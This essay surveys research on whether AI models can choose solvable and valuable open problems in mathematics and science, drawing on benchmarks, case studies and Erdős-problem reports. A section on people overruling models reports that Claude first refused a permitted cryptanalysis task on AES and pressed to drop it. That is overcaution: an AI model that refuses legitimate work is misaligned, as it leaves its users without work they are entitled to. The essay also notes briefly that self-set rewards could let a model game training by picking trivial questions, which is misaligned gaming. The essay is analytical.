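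Zheng and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much a run could still improve was the gap between its score and other models' scores on the same task. After a long stretch without improvement, a run was less likely to improve soon, but any improvement that did come was no smaller. Neither signal is available for most open problems, because a partial proof has no score that a computer can track and nobody has a finished solution to compare it with.

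Apparent progress on a problem is a poor guide to whether a model will solve it. In Jenne and colleagues' experiment, the length of a failed attempt predicted success in the next pass no better than the number of statements proved in it did. Some of the apparent progress was illusory. In one later attempt, the model reported that a key inequality from the previous attempt was false, and in another it ruled out a route proposed in both earlier attempts.

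### Whether training will produce the skill

Some people expect models to learn to find tractable problems as a by-product of learning to solve hard ones. In the version debated online, a developer trains a model on difficult open problems and checks its proofs automatically. The model fails at almost everything at first, then learns to work on simpler cases and related questions because they bring it closer to the original goal. Some of its answers are new results, so it has learned to pose worthwhile questions that it can answer. With more training, it could become able to do research without guidance. Mathematicians, too, often find new results while working toward a harder one.

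Critics reply that a skill can be useful even if training cannot produce it. Telepathy would help social animals, but they have not evolved it. Training would reward a useful skill if it appeared, but the model must also be capable of the skill, and training must be able to reach it by small steps that each bring some reward. Critics also argue that small advances need not add up to a deep one, because a new concept may not be the sum of many easy lemmas.

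The telepathy comparison shows that the argument is incomplete, but it probably makes the skill seem harder to attain than it is. Most models in Barkan and colleagues' tests already predicted better than chance which programming tasks they would solve, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra may have done so on open conjectures. Zhao and colleagues' small model learned to skip competition questions it was likely to fail. Training therefore seems to have some existing ability to build on.

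A bigger difficulty is what the training rewards. If the model earns a reward only for proving its assigned problem, solving a simpler case earns nothing unless it leads to the full proof. A model that never finds a full proof therefore gets no feedback on which simpler cases were good choices. The developer could also reward solutions to questions the model sets itself, but then the easiest way to earn rewards is to choose trivial questions.

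Learning to break down an assigned problem is also different from learning which problem to pick from a list. The direct way to train a model to pick is to have it forecast its success on many open problems, attempt them all, and reward accurate forecasts. This can quickly improve its calibration, because it learns that it usually fails, but learning to tell the problems it can solve from the rest takes examples of success, which are expensive on hard problems. At about $10,000 per solution on FrontierMath Erdős, 30 examples would cost $300,000. Easier pools, such as the OEIS conjectures, would supply far more examples for the same money. But a model trained on those might learn mainly to spot neglected problems, which would be little help with a list that experts had chosen for its difficulty.

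## What happens when the model picks its own targets?

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes a system that searches research papers for open questions and decides which ones to attempt, so nobody has to supply a list of problems. The researchers chose to work in Banach space theory because they know the field well enough to check the proofs. The field studies certain spaces, usually with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length. The system used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which newer models had already surpassed when the paper came out in July 2026.

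### From a phrase to an attempt

The search begins with a script that collects preprints in functional analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes Banach spaces, and looks for phrases such as "Question", "Conjecture", "we ask" and "we do not know". The script makes no mathematical judgements and only marks passages for the model to read. Not every match is an open problem, because authors often answer their own question a page later or mention an old problem to report its solution.

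The script then ranks the papers to find serious questions that are specific enough for a model to attempt. Papers rank higher if they use the field's vocabulary, contain explicit questions and cite central work. The ranking also depends on publication details and the authors' affiliations. In the main run, 1,433 papers entered the queue.

The script divides the queue into twenty lanes, which copies of the model, called agents, work through. An agent first checks a shared record to see whether another has already tried the question or a close variant. It then reads the passage and judges whether the question is approachable. If so, it looks for a proof or a counterexample, or failing that, a special case or a clear obstacle. If it finds a published answer, it records it and moves on. When an attempt produces a substantial claim, the agent writes it up in a "packet" for people to review.

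| Choice | Made by |
|---|---|
| The field, the source of papers and the agents' instructions | The authors |
| Which papers enter the queue, and in what order | The script, using the authors' criteria |
| Which questions to attempt, and how | The model |
| Whether to call a result a full solution | The model, until a person reviews it |
| Which packets to review and publish | The authors |

The authors gave the agents no lemmas or proof strategies for particular problems. But they revised the instructions when they saw runs go wrong, and they let the model choose only from papers that had passed their filter.

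### What the run produced

| Type of record | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed full solutions | 126 |
| Claimed counterexamples | 102 |
| Partial results | 211 |
| Results that depend on an unproved step | 14 |
| Questions already answered in the literature | 256 |
| Attempt records | 925 |

For 140 of the 256 answered questions, another paper gave the answer explicitly. For the other 116, the answer followed from a known theorem once the agent had made the connection. These 256 outnumber the 228 claimed solutions and counterexamples. Searching for phrases like "we do not know" therefore also turns up many questions that are no longer open, since such phrases reflect only what the authors did not know at the time of writing.

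One of the published results partly answers a question by Barroso and Ferreira about the unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most one. They asked whether every infinite-dimensional Banach space has a map from the ball to itself that moves every point, moves some points by arbitrarily small distances, and never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor, however many times it is applied. The model built such a map for every space that splits into two infinite-dimensional parts, but the construction does not cover spaces that cannot be split this way. The first application of the map sends each point to one member of a pair, and each later application swaps the two members. The two members never coincide, but in some pairs they are extremely close together.

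These counts do not give a success rate. The 925 attempt records include failed attempts, literature searches, and notes that a paper answers its own question. Some records are about questions that also appear elsewhere in the table. The run left records for 945 of the 1,433 papers, and the published counts do not show whether the agents rejected the other third or never reached them. Judging whether the model chose well would also require knowing how it would have done on the questions it passed over.

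### Why 31 out of 41 is not an accuracy rate

People reviewed 41 packets, which the table above leaves out, and verified 31 (76%) and rejected 10. That rate is not a reliable estimate for the 228 unreviewed solutions and counterexamples, because Acuaviva and Acuaviva chose which packets to examine, a step they describe as identifying outputs worth checking. The chosen packets may have had clearer arguments than the rest, or covered topics the authors knew best. Some may also have been partial results, since the authors don't break the 41 down by type.

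If the 41 had been a random sample, the accuracy of the whole set would probably lie between 61% and 86%. Without a random sample, it could be anywhere from 12%, if every unreviewed claim is wrong, to 96%, if every one is right. These two figures assume that all 41 were among the 269 claimed solutions and counterexamples. Reviewing another 40 packets drawn at random would narrow this range a great deal.

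A verified proof may also turn out to be already known. The agents searched the literature for each claimed solution, but not exhaustively. Acuaviva and Acuaviva regard all claims of novelty as provisional.

### Five problems that people picked

The early results were better than the authors expected, so they also gave the model five harder problems. Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland, who work in the field, proposed two each, and Antonio Acuaviva proposed the fifth. The model solved all five, in the sense that it supplied the main ideas and most of the details.

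Kania's first problem builds on a classical theorem that every infinite-dimensional space contains infinitely many vectors of length one whose distances from each other all exceed one by some fixed margin. Kania asked whether, in complex spaces, such vectors can be chosen so that this remains true even after any of them are multiplied by complex numbers of size one, which can bring two vectors closer together. The model found two different proofs that they can.

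Four of the five proofs needed only small corrections and editing. The fifth, about a space called *L<sub>p</sub>*(*L*<sub>1</sub>), was much longer, and the authors had to reorganise it and fill in steps that the model had only indicated. They had proposed the problem partly as a technical test and hardly expected a solution.

The authors judge each of the five to be a meaningful advance, and say several could have supported a paper of their own, whereas the questions the pipeline looks for are often not central to the field. The same model could therefore solve more important problems than most of those it found for itself. This is partly because the pipeline did not search MathOverflow, where Beanland had posted one of his problems. However, earlier papers had raised Kania's first problem and described the *L<sub>p</sub>*(*L*<sub>1</sub>) question as a prominent open case. A script could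 find sentences like these, but it took a specialist to single out these two from thousands of others.

The five successes were selected for publication, and the paper gives no count of human-chosen problems that the model failed to solve. They therefore do not show that people choose more solvable problems than the model does.

### How much people had already narrowed the choice

In other cases where a model chose its own targets, people also set limits first. Khaitan and colleagues restricted the model to geometric analysis, excluded the most famous problems and required an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. The model drew up the list itself within those limits, but it described as open five conjectures that other people had already settled.

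It also settled two conjectures while compiling the list. One was that every convex body, in any number of dimensions, has a surface area below 2 when area is weighted by a bell-shaped curve, so that parts farther from the origin count for less. A nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8 is a counterexample, with a weighted area of about 2.01. Choosing a problem can therefore be hard to separate from solving it, because a quick test of whether a conjecture looks tractable may refute it.

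*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that had a more open choice of problem in its first autonomous run. It could choose any open problem in mathematics, theoretical computer science or quantum information with a record that a program can check, and then had to try to beat that record. An agent called the scout chose the problem of finding the largest possible set of 16-bit strings that remain distinguishable after any two bits are lost. The scout gave the record as 215 strings, but a second agent found a set of 223 on a public leaderboard. Without that check, the system could have rediscovered a published set and counted it as a new record. The system then searched for a set of 224 and did not find one.

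For the next two runs, Ganesan named a table of records and let the scout choose an entry. In one, it picked sorting networks with 31 inputs, which sort any 31 numbers through a fixed sequence of comparisons. Its rationale was that the record of 180 comparisons, unchanged since 2017, came from trimming a larger network and that nobody had improved it by evolutionary search. That was a sensible reason to think the record could be beaten, but the best attempt with 179 comparisons failed to sort one input pattern. Each of the three runs tied the existing record, and together they cost about $27.

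Ganesan's system improved on four of the nine record-type problems in mathematics and quantum information that he chose, but on none of the three it chose itself. If the four successes had fallen at random among the 12 problems, all of them would have been among Ganesan's nine about 25% of the time. Ganesan had also written the checking programs for his own problems and updated the agents' notes between sessions, so the difference may have little to do with who chose the problem.

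Outside mathematics, small changes in instructions may greatly change what a model chooses. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), coding agents proposed research questions, selected one, carried out the study and wrote a paper. When the instructions didn't specify a field, the first agent chose a calculation in classical probability and finished in about 12 minutes, although it was allowed three hours. When the instructions specified computer science, the agents stayed close to computer systems and AI tools. In one run, 7 of 15 proposed questions concerned compression, storage and similar matters, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's storage and computing.

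Fujimura then removed the field and added a hint about using open data to study societal problems. In the next run, 14 of 15 proposals concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals, in drinking water. Other instructions also changed between runs, so these were not controlled comparisons. The agents were also posing new questions rather than choosing known ones. Still, one or two sentences about the research area may determine most of what a model chooses to study.

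Outsiders often cannot see such sentences. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre considered the finding essentially the same as an unpublished one that a team in Copenhagen had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

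### When people overrule the model's choice

A model may also turn down a problem it can solve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge how safe the full cipher is. Claude at first refused, insisting that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. In one message it wrote, "If you want a different outcome, the target has to change".

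The researcher replied that models tend to think the task is impossible, so they do not try. Claude then rewrote the program directing its agents so that they would look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher raised the target to seven. When Claude later proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher refused and told it to find something worth publishing. The last of these prompts began, "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

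Three days later, Claude found the main idea for an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. Developing it cost about $100,000. People had assigned the problem, including the cipher, the number of rounds and the level of ambition, and Claude would have abandoned AES if it had been free to choose.

In a similar case in August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a different result along the way. It doubted this result at first and continued only after encouragement. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and AI models are limited.

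The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested, by contrast, was overconfident. It expected to settle six times as many conjectures as it did. Fame may explain the difference, because decades of text describe how hard AES and the Riemann hypothesis are, while an obscure conjecture in geometric analysis has no such reputation. A model that picks its own problems might therefore waste effort on obscure ones it can't solve and avoid famous ones it can. But the evidence for excessive caution consists of two published successes. Anthropic lists further successes against other ciphers but does not report how often the same encouragement failed.

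People also chose the problems behind other well-known results. When Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture, about maps defined by polynomials, was false, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

Sometimes nobody chooses the problem carefully. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began by giving ChatGPT randomly picked Erdős problems, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price later entered the 60-year-old problem on an idle afternoon without knowing its history. So a notable success does not show that a person or a model recognised beforehand that the problem was solvable.

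### The missing control arm

None of these projects compared the model's picks with other picks from the same pool. Biologists have made this comparison for the simpler task of choosing which genes to test. In Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), Claude chose genes using only what it already knew about biology, and found 85% more hits than random selection. Showing the model its earlier results raised the number of discoveries by 53%, but this gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels for hits and misses.

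Anthropic's *Accelerating scientific research* describes another laboratory that set out to compare genes chosen by Claude with genes chosen by experts. For open problems, it would be useful to compare the model's choices with both random and expert ones. The random comparison would show whether the model has any skill at choosing, and the expert comparison would show whether it could replace a person.

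The results from mathematics can't be combined into such a comparison:

| Who chose | Test | Model | Pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | Jenne and colleagues | Three GPT models in turn | Recent preprints | 125 of 200, with no expert check |
| An expert | Adamczewski and Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | Erdős problems | 2 of 68 |
| The model | Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Geometric analysis | 9 of 87 |

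The tests in the table used different problems, models, budgets and standards of proof, which explains why random choice appears to work six times as well as the model's judgement and 21 times as well as an expert's.

A proper experiment would take three sets of problems from one pool. The model would pick a fixed number, experts would pick the same number without seeing the model's list, and a computer would draw the third set at random. The same model would then attempt every problem in a fresh session, with the same budget for each and no indication of who had picked it. Judges who also didn't know who had picked each problem would check every solution to the same standard.

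The instructions must give the model and the experts the same aim, such as picking the problems this model is most likely to solve. Bloom did not pick problems by how solvable they were, so a model that did would have an unfair advantage over him. Effort spent choosing must also count towards the budget, because a model could solve problems while deciding which to pick, as Khaitan and colleagues' model did. Mathematicians should separately rate how much each problem matters, since a model could win by picking trivial ones.

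A first version would take little new work, because Claude Opus 4.8 has already tried all 492 conjectures in Adamczewski's test, which came from the integer-sequence catalogue, and settled 147. Working offline from the statements alone, the same model could now pick the 100 it thinks it is most likely to settle, and experts could pick the 100 they think it is most likely to settle. Researchers could then check both lists against the existing results. A random 100 would include about 30 of the settled conjectures, and would include 38 or more only about 3% of the time. The two lists would have to differ by about 12 settled conjectures to show with similar confidence that the model or the experts chose better. However, skill at choosing among these mostly neglected conjectures might not carry over to harder problems.

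Experiments on harder pools cost more. Suppose random picks succeed 3% of the time and the model's picks 9%. An experiment would need about 250 problems in each of the three arms to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would cost about $225,000 at $300 per attempt. With that many picks, a lift of three is possible only if the pool has at least 750 problems, more than the number of unsolved Erdős problems on Bloom's website.

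The Banach space project has a large enough source of questions. After the main run, the authors extended the scan to the modern literature in functional analysis and found 42,483 passages that might contain open questions, spread over 15,666 papers. Their script assigns papers to lanes by a formula that ignores the mathematics, so each lane is close to a random sample. An experiment could let agents in some lanes choose their questions as before and give agents in other lanes questions drawn at random. Experts would have to read the proofs from both groups, because nobody has formalized these questions in Lean.

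## Can models judge which problems are worth solving?

A model could succeed in such an experiment by picking problems that are solvable but trivial. In most pools of open problems, the more tractable problems tend to be less valuable.

This is because people have already looked through the problems and solved some of them. Suppose there are 400 new questions, each either important or unimportant and either easy or hard. Mathematicians start with the important, easy ones. After a few decades, they have settled 90 of those, 30 that are easy but unimportant, and 10 that are important but hard.

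| Kind of question | Posed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Important and easy | 100 | 10 |
| Unimportant and easy | 100 | 70 |
| Important and hard | 100 | 90 |
| Unimportant and hard | 100 | 100 |

Half of the easy questions were important at the start, but only 10 of the 80 that remain are. A model that can recognise only easy problems will therefore choose one few people care about seven times out of eight, while a model that can recognise only important problems will choose one it can't solve nine times out of ten. A model needs both skills to identify the ten in the first row. A new kind of solver adds problems to that row, since some that were hard for people will be easy for it, but it still has to find them.

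### Rating problems for interest

Mishra and colleagues found that reasoning models hardly separate interest from difficulty. They also measured how well models' ratings of interest agree with people's. They recruited 63 people online who had some college mathematics. Each person rated how interesting ten problems were on a scale from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The problems came from a set of 18, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

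The models predicted people's average ratings quite well. Each model's averages accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's averages. When Mishra and colleagues randomly split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did, although 18 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

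The models were worse at reproducing the range of people's opinions. Mishra and colleagues calculated how many points the ratings of a problem would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread of ratings into another's. By this measure, the two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B Instruct, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. Combining the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1.

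This variety matters for research because mathematicians with different tastes work on different problems, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all choose the same few.

The models also differed from people in their reasons for finding a problem interesting. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 competitors rated the importance of various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement. Their answers for each quality ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers.

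None of this shows that a model can recognise an important research problem. Competition problems are written to be solved in an hour or two, and they can be delightful without leading to further results. The value of a research problem depends largely on what its solution would make possible, which is hard to judge from the problem statement alone.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a judgement closer to that of a working researcher. The models compared proposals for research in AI safety, the study of risks from AI systems and how to prevent them. No proof checker can grade such proposals, so the test uses experienced researchers' preferences as its answer key.

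Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. After they limited how often any one proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

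On 92 pairs of proposals, the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the one the researcher preferred 60% of the time. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the other 18 models were indistinguishable from it. Other researchers, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion, agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time.

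Being newer did not help. The models whose scores were consistent with guessing included Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5.

One reason for the low scores is that models pay too much attention to the question that the proposals answer. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but their explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices on these pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

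Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, matching the researchers on 69% of those 74 pairs, according to the LessWrong post that introduced *TASTE*. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, compared with nine expected by chance. A model trained to be helpful may therefore prefer the proposal that most closely follows the request, even when experts think they would learn more from another one.

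More reasoning helped Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. It was the only model Baig and colleagues tested at different effort settings that improved in both of their test formats.

Commenters on the LessWrong post questioned whether the comparison with people was fair. One pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements, which the models had no chance to do. An author replied that, more precisely, models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before discussion, and with less confident judgements included, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Another commenter calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and had no web search. Both the people and the model therefore judged fairly quickly.

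The researchers' own errors probably don't explain the models' low scores. If the researchers are equally good judges and make mistakes independently, each must be right about 87% of the time for two of them to agree 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then match only about 87% of the labels. By the same arithmetic, a model that matches 60% of the labels is right about 64% of the time, still well below the researchers' 87%.

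### From two proposals to a thousand

A forced choice between two proposals shows which one a model prefers, but not whether it thinks either is worth doing. The test doesn't let the model reject both, as a funder should if both are poor. All the proposals also came from one model and had passed several rounds of filtering, so the test can't show whether models would recognise an outstanding idea proposed by a person.

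Choosing the best of many proposals is also much harder than choosing the better of two. Suppose 64 proposals enter a knockout tournament, and a model that picks the better proposal 60% of the time judges every match. The best proposal must win six matches in a row, which happens less than 5% of the time, three times as often as if the model picked winners at random. With a judge who is right 77% of the time, the best proposal wins about 21% of tournaments.

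Expert preferences may themselves be a poor guide, because they are opinions about work that nobody has done yet. Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues show how much this can matter. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural-language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers scored these and a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible.

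In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results, which reviewers again scored blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas. This eliminated the model's lead, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

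Those ideas came from a 2024 model, so ideas from newer models may do better. The lesson about judging ideas on paper depends less on the model, because expert reviewers overrated its proposals. The labels in TASTE are also judgments made on paper, so a model could learn to match them perfectly and still favour projects that disappoint.

### Better at designs than at questions

Models do much better once someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but tests only the last two. Each model receives one of eight open-ended problems in AI research and decides which experiments to run. The same separate agent writes the code for every model, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

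Sherburn measures experimental taste by how much computing a model's experiments use to reach a given score. A model that matches an expert with half the computing has twice the expert's taste. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested both skills in political science. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and collected more than 260 usable proposals. AI models and doctoral students in the field then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former advisor, without knowing which was which. These graders judged which design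 would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

On design, the graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the proposals of almost every model released in 2026 to Snyder's more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control separate a cause from the factors that usually accompany it. Early models tended to compare states that adopted a policy with states that did not, although the two groups may differ in many other ways.

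Most of the newest models still lost to Snyder on the importance of the question. Hall and Myers used his highly cited papers, a demanding standard that a typical political scientist might also fail to meet.

The human graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in their field, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The second explanation fits their experiment poorly, because graders who don't know who wrote a question can't favor it for having a human author. Every grader could still prefer Snyder's questions overall while disagreeing about particular pairs. But if experts can't agree on the better question in a given pair, a model can't learn to choose it from their verdicts.

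Mathematicians may agree more often than political scientists about which problems are worth solving. Epoch AI's editors sorted their open problems into four tiers of importance, and a conjecture that implies a dozen others has value that doesn't depend on taste. But nobody has published a test like Hall and Myers's for research mathematics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Posing new questions

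Judging an existing question is easier than inventing a good one. The mathematician Daniel Litt considers inventing good questions the harder part of much research. Programs that invent mathematical questions are older than language models, and their designers had to specify what counts as interesting. Mishra and colleagues describe systems such as AM, from 1976, and the later HR and Graffiti, which relied on hand-written rules of thumb, often hundreds of them. Such rules are laborious to write and don't transfer well between branches of mathematics.

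In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR produced the concept of *refactorable* numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton thought the idea interesting enough to publish, but the mathematicians Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already studied them in 1990. This overlap is decent evidence that HR's rules could pick out something mathematicians care about, and an early case of a machine rediscovering a published idea.

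Instead of writing rules by hand, some newer work uses evolutionary search to find formulas that score how interesting a piece of mathematics is. The formulas are tested by whether they lead a program to rediscover statements that people have written. However, a formula that is good at recovering known mathematics may undervalue a question unlike any that people have asked.

Other recent systems use a language model to filter the questions. A rubric that marks down routine exercises, like the one in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, can help prevent a drift towards trivial questions, but only if whoever applies it can tell which questions are interesting.

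Mishra and colleagues found reason to doubt that models can judge which model-written problems are worth solving. They had three models write 90 competition problems and removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty people then rated the problems without knowing that a model had written them. Each model's problems received an average rating between 59 and 63 out of 100, with no significant difference between the models. The raters did not score any human-written problems, so it isn't clear whether the models' problems were as interesting as human-written ones.

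The models' ratings of these model-written problems agreed with people's ratings much less than they had on human-written problems. The best judge's ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in people's, a correlation that could be due to chance. The models that best matched people's taste on human-written problems did no better than the others on model-written ones. A system that generates thousands of questions and keeps those it rates as interesting may therefore be filtering them almost at random.

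Mishra and colleagues suggest a possible cause. When they mapped the problems by similarity of content, the model-written and human-written ones mostly fell into separate groups. A model may have learned from its training data how people judge problems like the ones they write, but have little basis for judging unfamiliar kinds.

### Whether taste can be learned

Some researchers think models can learn taste the way they learn other skills, given enough examples of good and bad choices. The examples could come from citations, the results of finished research, or experts' opinions.

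Citations are the most plentiful evidence of which research is valuable, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training models on them. Models without such training are poor at judging research. In *TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and two colleagues, leading models at the time did badly when they had to predict, from summaries of two papers, which would gather citations faster. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste. A paper can collect them because its field is large or its authors are famous, and a model trained on citations might learn to favor fashionable topics.

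Experimental results are better evidence. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave models pairs of AI research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on standard tests. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 such pairs and could search for related papers was right 77% of the time. On pairs from natural-language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%.

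This is strong evidence that training can improve one part of taste, the ability to foresee which idea will work. It isn't evidence about the ability to judge whether a question is worth asking, because the two ideas in each pair had the same goal.

Models may be able to learn a large share of what researchers call taste. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions in their study and sorted the causes of disagreement. Only 21% of disagreements arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 32% came from misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work. Models could reduce this last group by reading carefully, and the differences in expectations by learning from results, which would leave a smaller core of real differences in values.

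Learning directly from expert opinions has had mixed results. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol improved and Claude Opus 5 did not. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher liked. The models only saw these examples in a prompt, and training on thousands of preferences might work better. But collecting reliable preferences is slow, because a researcher's preferences matched those of other researchers clearly more often than chance only when they were confident and given after a discussion.

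In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors doubted that training on one such test would improve research taste in general by much. The author argued that models would probably be much stronger already if taste carried over easily from one hard-to-check task to another.

The trend in experimental design gives more reason for optimism. By Sherburn's measure of computing saved, leading models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way and still double about every 15 months. By either measure, models improved quickly at a skill that many people had considered a matter of judgement. But the skill is unusually easy to practise, because experiments give a clear result within hours or days.

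Mathematicians can find out whether a proof is right much sooner than whether the theorem mattered. It can take decades for a result to become useful in another field. Developers could test a model by asking which conjectures from 1980 would turn out to be important, but recent training text already contains the answer. A fair test would need either a model trained only on text from before 1980, or new problems and a long wait.

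## How hard were the open problems that AI has solved?

Reports of AI successes often mention a problem's age, which measures how long ago somebody posed it, not how many mathematicians have tried to solve it. Suppose a good specialist has a 30% chance of solving a certain problem in a month of hard work. If ten such specialists have each tried independently for a month, the chance that the problem is still open is about 3%, but the same problem can stay open for a century if nobody works on it.

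Terence Tao similarly said in January 2026 that the hardest Erdős problems are vastly harder than the easiest, and that many of the easy ones have had no serious study, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. So a problem that an AI solves after 50 years may have stayed open because nobody had seriously tried to solve it.

A problem labeled "open" may also have been solved already. On Thomas Bloom's website, the label means roughly that somebody looked for a published solution and didn't find one. Aletheia's run turned up both overlooked solutions and misworded problems. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, when AI was not yet much involved, the status of 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved. Quanta Magazine notes that people had solved some of these years earlier.

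### Ten answers already in print

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site when he noticed problem 339, which looked too easy to be open. In the past he would have searched Google for a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine other Erdős problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

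OpenAI then announced the ten finds. Its researchers had said a GPT model "found" the solution to an Erdős problem, which The Decoder calls technically true because the model had found it in the literature. GPT-5 had not solved any open problems, but anyone who took "found" to mean "proved" would have thought it had solved ten.

The search was still useful. Some papers that settle Erdős problems never mention Erdős, so a search for his name would miss them. Solutions to the more obscure problems are rarely worth a journal article or cited, so they can easily go unnoticed.

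Other people made the same mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that this had happened to him once before. On 4 January 2026, he and Liam Price had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

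By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Scientific American reports that the tools mostly helped by searching the literature, though in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. The total therefore mostly reflects existing solutions that had been missing from the records.

### The long tail

A few Erdős problems are famous, but many others have received almost no attention. In January 2026, Tao described a trade-off in the AI-assisted solutions so far between how difficult they were and how much of the work AI had done. The solutions that models produced without human help were short and mostly followed a standard technique, often one already used to prove a very similar result. In other cases, a model improved an existing solution, for example by turning a partial answer into a full one. Moderately complicated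 and novel solutions came from long exchanges in which people used AI for key steps. In the most difficult papers, people did most of the mathematics and used AI for secondary tasks such as code and references.

The problems that models solved by themselves were mostly easy, which Tao attributed partly to selection. Running an autonomous system on hundreds of problems takes little human effort, so such systems try many questions that no one else has bothered with. Someone who is going to spend weeks working with a model will choose a more interesting problem. Even a model that could solve some hard problems would therefore solve mostly easy ones when run on a long list. Tao estimated that 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with minimal help.

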